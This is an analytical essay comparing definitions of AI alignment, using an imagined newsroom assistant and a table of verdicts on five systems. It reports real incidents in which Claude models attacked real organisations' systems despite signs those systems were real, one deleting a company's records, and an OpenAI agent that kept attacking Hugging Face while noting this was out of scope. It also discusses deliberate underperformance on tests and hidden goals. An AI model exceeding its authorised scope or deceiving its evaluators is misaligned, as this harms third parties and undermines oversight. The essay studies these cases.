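Nadia couldn't have told the developers at the start that she would mind how similar the articles were, because she found out by reading fifty of them. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) discusses earlier research which found that people's standards change as they see what a model produces, an effect the researchers called "criteria drift". If a definition fixes the target before anyone uses the system, such a change counts as a mistake in the specification. A process definition treats it as a normal part of alignment, which the system needs some way to respond to.

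General-purpose models strengthen the case for treating alignment as a continuing process. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* points out that nobody can list every possible use and output of such a model, so nobody can fully align it by working through a list. Users will be the first to discover some failures, so *Co-Constructing Alignment* objects to treating them as passive recipients of values specified by others. In its workshop, people used diaries of misalignment to discuss how they understood the problem and how they wanted to contribute.

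A process definition also draws attention to work that other definitions make easy to neglect. McKinlay and colleagues found little research on calibration. Most evaluations used simulations or mathematical proofs, usually in scenarios the researchers had invented for their own method, which made methods hard to compare. Studies involving people mostly tried to model their values, and very few tested whether a system stayed aligned with those people in use.

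### No finishing line and no clear failure

The newspaper's owner may want to know whether the assistant is aligned before paying for it. If alignment never finishes, the most anyone can tell the owner is that the process has started. McKinlay and colleagues say that even an appropriately aligned first version won't stay that way for ever, which means it needs regular checks. They don't say how often to make these checks or what to do when the assistant does badly on one.

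This sentence about the first version also still relies on the idea of alignment as a state. It describes "value-aligned" systems that become misaligned without calibration, and noticing this requires comparing the system with a target at a particular time. It would be clearer to use "aligned" for the match on a given date and another word, such as "maintenance", for the work of preserving it. Similarly, a restaurant's hygiene certificate from March is useful even if the restaurant fails an inspection in September.

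*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, writes the problem down in a way that allows for such dated checks. It suggests training a model to minimise

`L_align = L_pref^(t)(θ) + λR(π_θ, π_<t) − γM_<t`

where `L_pref^(t)(θ)` measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits people's preferences at time t. R penalises departures from earlier versions of the model that people had already found to be aligned, and M is an optional term for remembering past preferences. The weights λ and γ set how much the past counts. When the newspaper decides to stop naming people accused of minor offences, for example, R should help to keep the assistant from forgetting that it mustn't print victims' addresses. If λ is too large, though, the assistant will go on naming the accused.

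The formula gives a score for each date, but it takes the current preferences as given. Suppose Nadia rejects 30 of the assistant's 100 drafts in January and 10 of 100 in June. The assistant may have improved, or she may have got used to it. She could find out by judging January's drafts again in June, undated and mixed with new ones. If she again rejects about 30 of the old drafts, her standards haven't changed and the assistant has improved. If she rejects only 10 of them, the assistant may not have improved at all, and somebody should ask why her standards changed. This test works only if the paper keeps its old drafts and judgments, which is another reason to follow Großmann's advice and fix a target for each round of testing.

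People can also follow a process correctly and achieve nothing. Nadia might report invented quotations every Friday, and the developers might adjust the assistant every Monday, without reducing the number of invented quotations. *SPEAR* (2026) offers a partial remedy by specifying what the process should "develop, maintain, and repair": shared understanding, appropriate agency and calibrated reliance. One can measure at least the last of these. If Nadia trusts every quotation while 4% are false, her reliance is badly calibrated, even if she meets with the developers often. But good calibration isn't enough for alignment either, since she could be perfectly calibrated about an assistant that invents half its quotations.

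### When people do all the adapting

A company could use the idea of aligning humans to AI as an excuse for not fixing its product. Suppose the assistant produces 300 quotations a month and invents 12 of them, and its developer responds by offering a course on checking quotations against recordings. Nadia takes the course, catches 11 of the 12 and stops complaining. The partnership now works better, but the assistant hasn't changed, and Nadia spends 20 hours a month checking all 300 quotations at four minutes each.

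Shen and colleagues can reasonably reply that the adaptation they describe includes criticism. When an AI system isn't aligned with people, they want users to trust it less, in line with its abilities and track record. They also call for audits, and for training and monitoring tools that help people spot dangerous behaviour and step in. A user with these skills is less likely to accept a faulty system. But they ask for equal emphasis on both processes and give no rule for deciding whether the people or the system should change when the two are misaligned. Nadia's course counts as aligning humans to AI even if no one ever repairs the assistant.

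McKinlay and colleagues worry more directly that people may drift away from their own ideal values, and they propose "value checks" for people as well as machines. *Constructive Alignment* goes further and treats a system's influence on people's preferences as the main subject of alignment. It says that changes in what people value should be coherent, well informed, and endorsed on reflection, that manipulation should be limited, and that the changes should leave people more capable. Under these conditions, it would matter whether Nadia had learned something about journalism or had merely given up. The conditions also bring back an outside standard for judging the process, which the process definitions had mostly left out. Reflective endorsement is also hard to test, since someone used to poor drafts may sincerely endorse lower standards.

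Some adaptation is useful. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, argue that alignment should make systems complement people rather than simply imitate them, and that researchers should study how human and model behaviour change together over time. In *Co-Alignment* (2025), pairs in which both sides adapted succeeded at 85.5% of navigation tasks, compared with 70.3% when only one side did. However, the experiment used computer surrogates, and real people might have resented having to change. The method limits how far behaviour can shift, but the paper doesn't specify how much influence over people would be acceptable. A limit on the amount of change would also allow harmful changes if they were small, such as an editor becoming slightly more careless.

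The objection is much weaker if people change their beliefs and skills without lowering their standards. Pedestrians had to learn to cross roads safely when cars arrived, but manufacturers still have to fit brakes that work. Developers could apply the same principle by reporting results for the two directions separately. In Nadia's case, the assistant invents 12 quotations a month and the newspaper prints one. The first number measures how well the assistant behaves and the second measures how well Nadia copes with it, so training her more thoroughly can improve only the second.

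## The same systems judged under each definition

Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is aligned. Applying eight of the definitions to the same five systems shows where this happens. Four of the systems are simple inventions:

- A chatbot writes convincing letters for the man who sells shares in a gold mine that doesn't exist. He asked for the letters, and he runs the chatbot himself.
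- A recommender raises clicks on a video site, as its owner intended, and keeps users up so late that they regret it.
- A booking assistant tries to get people the train tickets they want, but it picks the wrong date one time in three and reports every booking as correct.
- An office assistant has passed every test. Its developers trained it on an objective that stated exactly what they wanted, but it learned a different goal and will empty the safe once it knows the combination.

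The fifth case really happened, and the verdict on it depends on the details.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude language models by asking them to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which the model believed, or had at least been told by the testers, that it was in a simulated exercise without internet access. A configuration mistake had left the internet open, and the models entered the systems of real organisations. One model deleted a company's records. The prompts didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

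Anthropic's first report, in July, covered three of the incidents. At that point the company thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that it had trusted those statements too much.

The most worrying incident involved the model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs after only about 1% of its actions. At one point it wrote that its next step would not be okay on a real service, then decided the service was probably simulated. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm but continued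 about as often as before. It abandoned its planned route only when a message stated outright that the system was real.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a copy, and stopped when it realised its mistake. It usually carried on in replays, so it may have stopped by chance.

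Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned in that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing the task and recklessly pursued it even when this could cause harm. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

### The verdicts

In this table, the structural definition is LaCroix's, and the four-party account comes from the report on AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues. An asterisk marks a verdict that the authors themselves give on a closely similar case. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions. These include every verdict on the Claude models, since all the definitions came out before Anthropic reported the incidents.

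| Definition | Swindler's chatbot | Recommender | Booking assistant | Office assistant | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Aligned | Not settled | Aligned* | Misaligned | Not settled |
| Russell and Norvig | Not settled | Not settled | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Structural definition | Aligned for him, misaligned for his victims | Aligned for the owner, misaligned for users* | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
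| Four-party account | Misaligned | Misaligned* | Misaligned | Not settled | Misaligned |
| ε-value alignment | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Norm scoring | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| RICE | Misaligned* | Misaligned | Not settled | Misaligned* | Misaligned |
| HHH | Misaligned* | Misaligned | Misaligned | Not settled | Misaligned |

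### Whose wishes count

The definitions disagree about the chatbot and the recommender mainly because they differ on the second opening question: with whom is the system aligned? The chatbot is intent-aligned because it is trying to do what its operator wants. ε-value alignment takes one person's reward function as given, and the table uses the swindler's for the chatbot and the owner's for the recommender. Under a pensioner's reward function, the chatbot would be badly misaligned because of its letters. Russell and Norvig's definition refers to "our" preferences, which could be the swindler's or the pensioners', so it doesn't settle whether the chatbot is aligned.

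LaCroix judges a system's alignment separately for each principal. He expects misalignment to have the most serious consequences when the people a system affects are not those who build or profit from it, as when an algorithm optimizes for corporate profit at the expense of public welfare.

Korinek and Balwit call the two sides of this disagreement direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to other people, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and changes nothing. They call this a failure of social alignment, because the system achieved the goal he gave it. They use another version,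 in which Mark is dismayed by what the recommender does, to illustrate how operators can fail at direct alignment by choosing too narrow a goal. The two recommenders could run identical code, since the cases differ only in what Mark wants.

Intent alignment is harder to apply to a recommender. Christiano says alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low levels of capability, for example if an assistant can't recognise or communicate with the person it serves. A program that only ranks videos may be in this position, since it may raise clicks without representing its owner at all, let alone trying to do what the owner wants.

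The verdicts also depend on the third question, about the target. RICE, HHH and the four-party account all include a moral standard, so under all three the chatbot should refuse to write the letters even though its only user wants them. Ji and colleagues also treat misuse as a borderline case, so their verdict on the chatbot is less certain than it appears in the table. For the recommender, Gabriel and colleagues point out that people can click on a link without benefiting from it. The verdict is the same under HHH if "harmless" has its ordinary meaning, although Askell and colleagues wrote their criteria for assistants that talk with people.

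### Motives, objectives and behaviour

The first question, what is being aligned, matters for both the booking assistant and the office assistant. Under intent alignment, which concerns motives, the booking assistant is aligned despite its mistakes, and the office assistant is misaligned despite its perfect record. The booking assistant resembles the assistant in Christiano's example, who mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges.

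Brown and colleagues define ε-value alignment by how much reward a policy loses, so the booking assistant is misaligned despite its good intentions. The office assistant is also misaligned if the environment includes situations in which it knows the combination.

Both assistants are aligned under Russell and Norvig's definition, because their developers gave them the right objective. This is reasonable for the booking assistant, which needs better skills or information. But the office assistant, like the maze agent that looked for red things, shows that the definition misses systems that are given the right objective and pursue a different one.

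Under the four-party account, the booking assistant is misaligned because it harms its users without benefiting anyone. The office assistant hasn't yet harmed anyone, and the account doesn't specify whether a plan is enough to make it misaligned. HHH is similarly hard to apply. An assistant that conceals its plan isn't honest in the ordinary sense, but every answer a tester has seen may be helpful, honest and harmless.

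The booking assistant also shows why it matters whether alignment comes in degrees (the fourth question). Suppose a correct ticket is worth 90 to a passenger and a wrong one −60. The assistant gets two bookings in three right, so its expected value is 60 − 20 = 40, compared with 90 for an assistant that never makes a mistake. The loss is 50, so the assistant is misaligned if ε is 25 and aligned if ε is 60. The table assumes that passengers won't accept a loss as large as 50.

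The assistant also fails under HHH, but for a different reason. It makes a real attempt at the task, but it is dishonest about its accuracy when it reports every booking as correct. If it warned passengers that it got one date in three wrong, it might pass. RICE doesn't settle the case, because it is unclear how much a lack of skill counts against a system with the right objective.

### Why norm scoring gives no verdict

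Sierra and colleagues score a rule against a value from one person's point of view, so applying their formula to a case requires specifying the rule, the value and the person. The rule "Write whatever the user asks for" would probably score badly on honesty for a pensioner and well on wealth for the swindler. They say the norms a system follows determine its alignment with a value, so someone who had made these three choices could use the method to judge the chatbot or the recommender.

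It is less suited to the two assistants. Sierra and colleagues say they are not concerned with agents' actual motives, and in their model agents change the world only through actions that comply with the rules. A good rule against theft would therefore get a high score even though the office assistant intends to break it.

### Judging the Claude models

The definitions judge the Claude incidents differently because they differ on what is aligned and what the target is. If the target is the instructions in the prompt, it is hard to find an instruction that the models broke, because the prompts set no limits on where they could look. The models clearly failed if the target is what Anthropic intended, since they entered real organisations' systems.

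Whether the models count as intent-aligned depends on why they went wrong. If Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, it made a mistake about the world, which Christiano's definition allows. If it reached that belief because the belief let it continue, it is much harder to say it was trying to do what Anthropic wanted. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. But the model's answers to follow-up questions contradicted each other, and it admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told its answer would be private, compared with 13% otherwise.

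Opus 4.7's behaviour is somewhat easier to defend. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its error may have been mostly that it thought it had permission. Judging all the Claude models together would hide this difference.

Großmann mentions another incident from 2026 that is easier to judge. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because its peers were doing it. That agent wasn't aligned with people's intent, because it recognised what they intended and carried on anyway.

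Großmann's warning about judging by outcomes is also relevant to the Claude incidents, because the companies might not have been harmed if someone had configured the tests correctly. But Anthropic already had a standard from before the harm, because Mythos 5 had itself written that the step it was considering would be unacceptable on a real service.

Under Russell and Norvig's definition, the problem is that the objective "find the hidden information" leaves out other things people care about, such as staying out of strangers' computers. A machine designed to treat its objective as possibly incomplete would have had a reason to stop and ask.

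LaCroix's definition also covers the false statement about internet access. Anthropic didn't know that the internet was open, while the models had plenty of evidence that it was. This gap in knowledge is closer to that of the economists' hotel manager, who knows things the owner doesn't, than most of LaCroix's own examples are. The organisations whose systems the models entered had no say in the tests, so the case also falls on his principals axis.

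ε-value alignment gives a less forgiving verdict than it may seem to deserve. In a closed simulation, the same actions might have cost nobody anything, but on the real internet they caused a loss, so changing the environment changed the verdict. Brown and colleagues also treat a policy as a choice of action in each actual state of the world. Their formula therefore makes no allowance for an agent that someone has misinformed about which state it is in.

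The fifth question, whether alignment is a property or a process, doesn't explain any of the disagreements in the table, because each verdict applies to a system at one time. It matters more for what happens afterwards. Anthropic added tests modelled on the incidents and ran a simulated version on newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower rates are weak evidence about what the newer models would do on the real internet, because those models did harm only after saying, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

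### Which definitions fit together

Some verdicts, such as those on the chatbot, only appear to conflict, because they refer to different targets. Verdicts on intent alignment and ε-value alignment can also differ without contradiction even when they refer to the same person, because intent alignment describes a motive and ε-value alignment describes a loss. The booking assistant is trying to help its passengers but causes them too much loss. The hospital robot that merely dislikes being outside the laboratory causes the doctor no loss, although it isn't trying to help her.

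Russell and Norvig's definition works better alongside intent alignment, which covers the goal the office assistant actually learned. Norm scoring can be used with any of the other definitions because it judges rules. For example, one can say both that Anthropic's prompts needed a rule about which systems were in scope and that the models were reckless without one.

Requiring a single system to meet several definitions at once is harder. A chatbot cannot both write the swindler's letters and refuse to write them, so its developer has to decide whether the user's wishes or the moral standard takes priority. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* argues that alignment covers three ideals that engineers cannot always pursue together.

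Anthropic faced a choice of this kind when it trained Mythos 5. One version practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded for accepting failure. A second version trained without these tasks and was also penalised for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks removing the impossible tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

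## Whether scholars are converging on one definition

Scholars of alignment have largely settled on a phrase, but they agree much less about the goal it describes. Similarly, parents, teachers and ministers all want "good schools", but some mean high exam results and others mean happy children. Even those who mean exam results can disagree about which exam to use. Where alignment scholars do agree on a test, it covers only one kind of failure.

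### The shared sentence

In 2026, Großmann and LaCroix separately reported the common understanding of alignment in almost the same words, as getting AI systems to act in accordance with "human intentions or values". Ji and colleagues wrote "human intentions and values" in 2023, and Smart and colleagues referred in 2026 to systems aligned with human values. All three 2026 papers cite Gabriel. Großmann also cites Leike and colleagues, and Smart and colleagues also cite Ji, Askell and Russell.

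This is good evidence of a shared phrase, but the citations don't show a shared target. Gabriel treats intentions and values as different targets and argues for values. Leike and colleagues chose intentions, and only those of a single user. Because the shared sentence contains the word "or", a writer can cite both works without choosing between the targets. The swindler's chatbot, for example, would count as aligned with intentions but not with values.

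Großmann and LaCroix also quote the sentence to criticise it as underspecified. McKinlay and colleagues found many definitions shallow, even though they counted a proposed method as an indirect definition.

Other papers define alignment differently. Jha and colleagues quote a 2023 definition that refers to goals, interests and values "as envisioned by their designers", and a 2024 definition in which developers tune a model to the norms of its users' community. A chatbot that is blunt, as its designers intended, but is used by a very polite community would be aligned under the first definition but not the second.

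### Glossaries and standards

A glossary or technical standard could settle the term's definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than a hundred people from 13 countries helped prepare, defines alignment in its glossary as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". It adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. The 2025 edition treated alignment in much the same way, so the wording has been fairly stable.

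Stuart Russell sat on the report's steering committee, and the contributors included Dan Hendrycks, Tan Zhi-Xuan and lead writers such as Casper and Mindermann. Russell's textbook defines alignment by people's true preferences, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that preferences are the right target. Hendrycks's textbook discusses alignment mainly in terms of deception, power-seeking and control. Contributors don't necessarily endorse every line of a report, but Russell, Zhi-Xuan and Hendrycks could all accept this entry because "intended" doesn't specify whose intentions count. A note under the glossary says that authors use non-equivalent definitions and that the entries apply only to that report.

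A definition in a formal standard would carry more weight. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission are amending their standard on AI terminology to cover generative AI. The draft, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (ISO/IEC, 2025), gives numbered definitions of "token", "prompt" and "large language model", but not of "alignment". A later clause describes AI alignment as "the endeavour of ensuring that AI system use and outcomes are aligned with" people's values and expectations and with human-centric objectives.

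The ISO/IEC draft defines "alignment" using the word "aligned". It also applies the term to a system's use and outcomes, while the Singapore entry applies it to the system itself. If outcomes count, the draft's wording is open to Großmann's objection to judging by consequences. The wording may still change, since voting on the draft closed in November 2025 and one standards catalogue gives March 2027 as the publication date.

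BlueDot, which runs a course on AI alignment, warns its students that there is "no strict consensus" on which name belongs to which idea. It defines alignment as making AI systems try to do what their creators intend, then lists ten alternatives from researchers and companies, some far more demanding than others. Holden Karnofsky's definition requires very powerful systems "that don't aim to bring down civilization", a standard the booking assistant with the wrong dates would easily meet. Jan Leike's requires a system to do "the intended task as well as it could". The booking assistant might meet this standard too if it couldn't do better, although the 2018 paper that Leike co-wrote counted incompetence as misalignment.

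BlueDot suggests two reasons for the confusion. The field is new and unusually broad, and AI researchers have an incentive to present their work as good for society, which stretches the meaning of any term they adopt. Companies have a similar incentive. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method made them value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently evaluated. Companies have little reason to define such a term more precisely if buyers accept it as it is.

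### Three ideals under one name

Jha and colleagues make the fullest case against convergence in a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They argue that researchers use "AI alignment" for at least three ideals, which differ in what is aligned and what it is aligned with.

| Ideal | What is aligned | With what | When a system is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Behaviour that engineers can measure on particular tasks | Developers' intentions | Its output falls short of the most competent output |
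| Social Judiciousness | AI systems in realistic use | A moral or social standard from outside | It creates, prolongs or worsens harmful social trends |
| Takeover Avoidance | What very advanced AI optimises for | Targets that don't involve taking over | It optimises for undesirable effects in the world |

Under Task Reliability, a program that describes photographs becomes more aligned as its descriptions become more accurate. Jha and colleagues also put most fine-tuning of language models in this category, including the work of Ouyang and colleagues. Social Judiciousness requires looking beyond the model to the people and institutions around it. Harm may come from skewed training data, or from powerful or malicious people who use a system for their own ends. Takeover Avoidance concerns future systems that might pursue a goal nobody chose and hide it until people could no longer interfere.

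Jha and colleagues then draw two distinctions to show that these ideals can conflict. The first is between harms from competence and harms from incompetence. For example, a takeover would require a very competent system, whereas predictive policing software that has learned a biased association does harm because it performs its task badly. Social Judiciousness covers both kinds of harm.

This is why making a chatbot invent fewer facts can please people who worry about misinformation but, without specific countermeasures, alarm those who worry about an AI takeover. A system with a more accurate picture of the world, including its own situation, can more easily deceive its overseers. For example, it could recognise a test of dangerous abilities and fail it on purpose.

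The second distinction is between positive alignment, which concerns the properties we want a system to have, and negative alignment, which concerns those we don't want. The two can be logically equivalent, since doing only what we want is the same as doing nothing we don't want, but engineers check them differently. They can give a model a fixed set of maths problems and count the right answers, whereas nobody can list everything it shouldn't do. A model can therefore get better at maths while inventing more facts, as Jha and colleagues say happened with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Similarly, engineers who train a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable may teach it to hide its intentions. Task Reliability is mostly about positive alignment, and the other two ideals are about negative alignment.

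### Whether a trade-off rules out a common concept

Jha and colleagues call it implausible that a single broad concept of alignment covers all three ideals. They think the ideals conflict in the way that being red all over conflicts with being green all over. If any intervention helps one ideal and hinders another, they argue, no single ideal can unify them.

This doesn't follow, because the comparison with red and green would hold only if no system could have both properties. A chatbot could be accurate and have no aim of taking power. The conflict is between two effects of one intervention, and the countermeasures that Jha and colleagues mention might remove it. Similarly, a school that adds maths lessons may have to cut music, but a school can still teach both well, and a parent's idea of a good school can include both.

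It fits the video recommender better. If the owner wants people to watch until they are exhausted, no recommender can fully serve the owner and also avoid harming users. But Baum would describe this as alignment with one target and misalignment with another, using one general concept of alignment as a match between a system and a target. Jha and colleagues have good evidence that people apply that concept differently and that nobody can maximise "alignment" without choosing among targets, but they don't show that the general concept is missing.

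They also argue that the disagreements aren't purely about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prioritize other ideals must find a takeover implausible. This is probably true of many of them, but it weakens the case for separate concepts. Two parents can disagree about whether homework helps children learn and still mean the same thing by "a good school". If researchers on bias would agree that an AI system that seized power was misaligned, they share that part of the concept with researchers who worry about a takeover, and the two groups disagree about how likely a takeover is.

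A more modest objection is that the ideals differ but rarely conflict, so there is "good enough" convergence. Jha and colleagues find this more plausible and accept that some work serves all three ideals, such as filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models. But evaluations vary widely. The EU's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing the ideals, so an official worried about racial bias could end up with an audit of whether a model can copy itself. Jha and colleagues say anyone who believes the ideals are broadly complementary still has to argue for it.

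The audit example supports Jha and colleagues' advice to use more precise terms. It is weaker evidence of competing priorities, because the official could order both audits. Jha and colleagues give examples of the ideals conflicting but don't count how often this happens. They tell critics who ask for data that researchers must separate the concepts before measuring conflicts between them. For instance, they propose measuring how much a reduction in invented facts increases the abilities a system would need to scheme against people. It is reasonable to separate the concepts first, but until someone measures the conflicts, "good enough" convergence remains possible.

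### Who works with whom

Jha and colleagues support their case with a study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Jha and colleagues say it shows that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mainly cite their own side, but it measured who writes papers together. Roytburg and Miller deliberately avoided using citations as a measure, because they consider them a noisy sign of intellectual influence.

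The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. The study then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set.

They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety author and 68.2% for those involving an ethics author. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the two sides is included in each side's figure but counted only once in the total. The percentages imply that for every 100 collaborations between two safety authors, there were about 77 between two ethics authors and 36 between a safety author and an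 ethics author. If authors from two groups of similar size chose partners without regard to side, roughly half of all collaborations would be between the two sides.

The divide also appears in longer chains of co-authors. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

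Two details make the divide look less stark. First, 51% of the mapped authors matched keywords from both sides. The three percentages fit together only if the calculation leaves these authors out or assigns each to one side. Second, Roytburg and Miller call the links between the communities fragile because 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

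The study also can't show what anyone means by "alignment", because people who never write together may use the word in the same way, and co-authors may disagree about it. Roytburg and Miller say that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice, but they base this on reading the literature, not on the network. The network does help explain how different meanings could last. Co-authors have to settle on a definition, or at least notice that they disagree, and fewer pairs of safety and ethics researchers write together than one would expect by chance.

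### An empty word or a vague one

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word with no fixed meaning that different groups can rally behind while each defines it differently. Kirk and colleagues found researchers who wanted AI to match people's standards, wants, motives, preferences, intents, expectations or goals. They argue that "alignment" is so abstract that hardly anyone objects to it.

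The abstraction has to end when someone collects training data, because raters need to be asked a question. Kirk and colleagues therefore propose that researchers report two choices. One is whether they ask about quality in general or about named qualities, such as honesty. The other is whether they define those qualities in detail or let the raters interpret them. They call these last two approaches "prescriptive" and "descriptive", though "descriptive" here has nothing to do with descriptive definitions of alignment. The choices combine in four ways:

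| | Researchers define the terms | Raters interpret the terms |
|---|---|---|
| General quality | "Which summary is best?", with a detailed guide to good summaries | "Which answer is better?", with no guidance |
| Named qualities | "Which answer is more informative?", with a training video and instructions | "Which response is more harmful?", with "harmful" left undefined |

Bai and colleagues' data on helpfulness and harmlessness belongs in the bottom right. The most extreme case Kirk and colleagues found was a study that asked raters how much an edited response improved "alignment with human values" and left the raters to decide what that phrase meant.

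The second choice affects how to interpret disagreement among raters. Suppose 70 of 100 raters call a joke harmless and 30 call it harmful. If the researchers defined "harmful" precisely, some raters probably misapplied the definition, and the researchers may retrain them or go with the majority. If the raters were free to interpret the word, the split shows how people see the joke, and a majority vote would discard that information. Kirk and colleagues point to a paper that called the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, treated disagreement as noise.

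They recommend that researchers report which of the four combinations they use, but don't favor any one of them. Reporting this would make datasets much easier to compare. It wouldn't settle whom a system should serve, or show that a model trained on the data behaves as the raters wanted.

"Empty" is also too strong a word for "alignment", and "vague" describes it better. Kirk and colleagues expect people to disagree at the margins more than at the extremes. Raters will assume without instructions that a chatbot shouldn't try to kill anyone, just as people who disagree about abortion can support a right to life, so the term has some content. Their political point doesn't depend on the term being empty, because a company can also use a vague term to present a few American crowdworkers' judgments about what is "harmful" as human values.

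### Agreement on what counts as a failure

Researchers come closest to sharing a test for misalignment when they investigate incidents. Großmann notes that OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, both adopted working definitions of misalignment in 2026. Both definitions include unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour, whether or not it causes harm. METR described the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as misalignment, and Anthropic used the same word for its Claude models' reckless behaviour.

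Scholars agree to some extent on both the target and the test for this kind of failure. The target is what the people in charge intended or authorised, and investigators can test for it by comparing an agent's permissions with its logs. But the recommender would pass this test, because its owner authorised everything it did. The swindler's chatbot would also pass if the swindler counts as the person in charge.

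Roytburg and Miller would like safety and ethics researchers to share a broader test, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats different groups fairly. Jha and colleagues consider plans to unify the two literatures premature while the concepts remain unclear. Researchers may not need to agree on a shared concept before adopting a shared test, but they would have to agree on how many successful jailbreaks and how much unfairness the test should allow.
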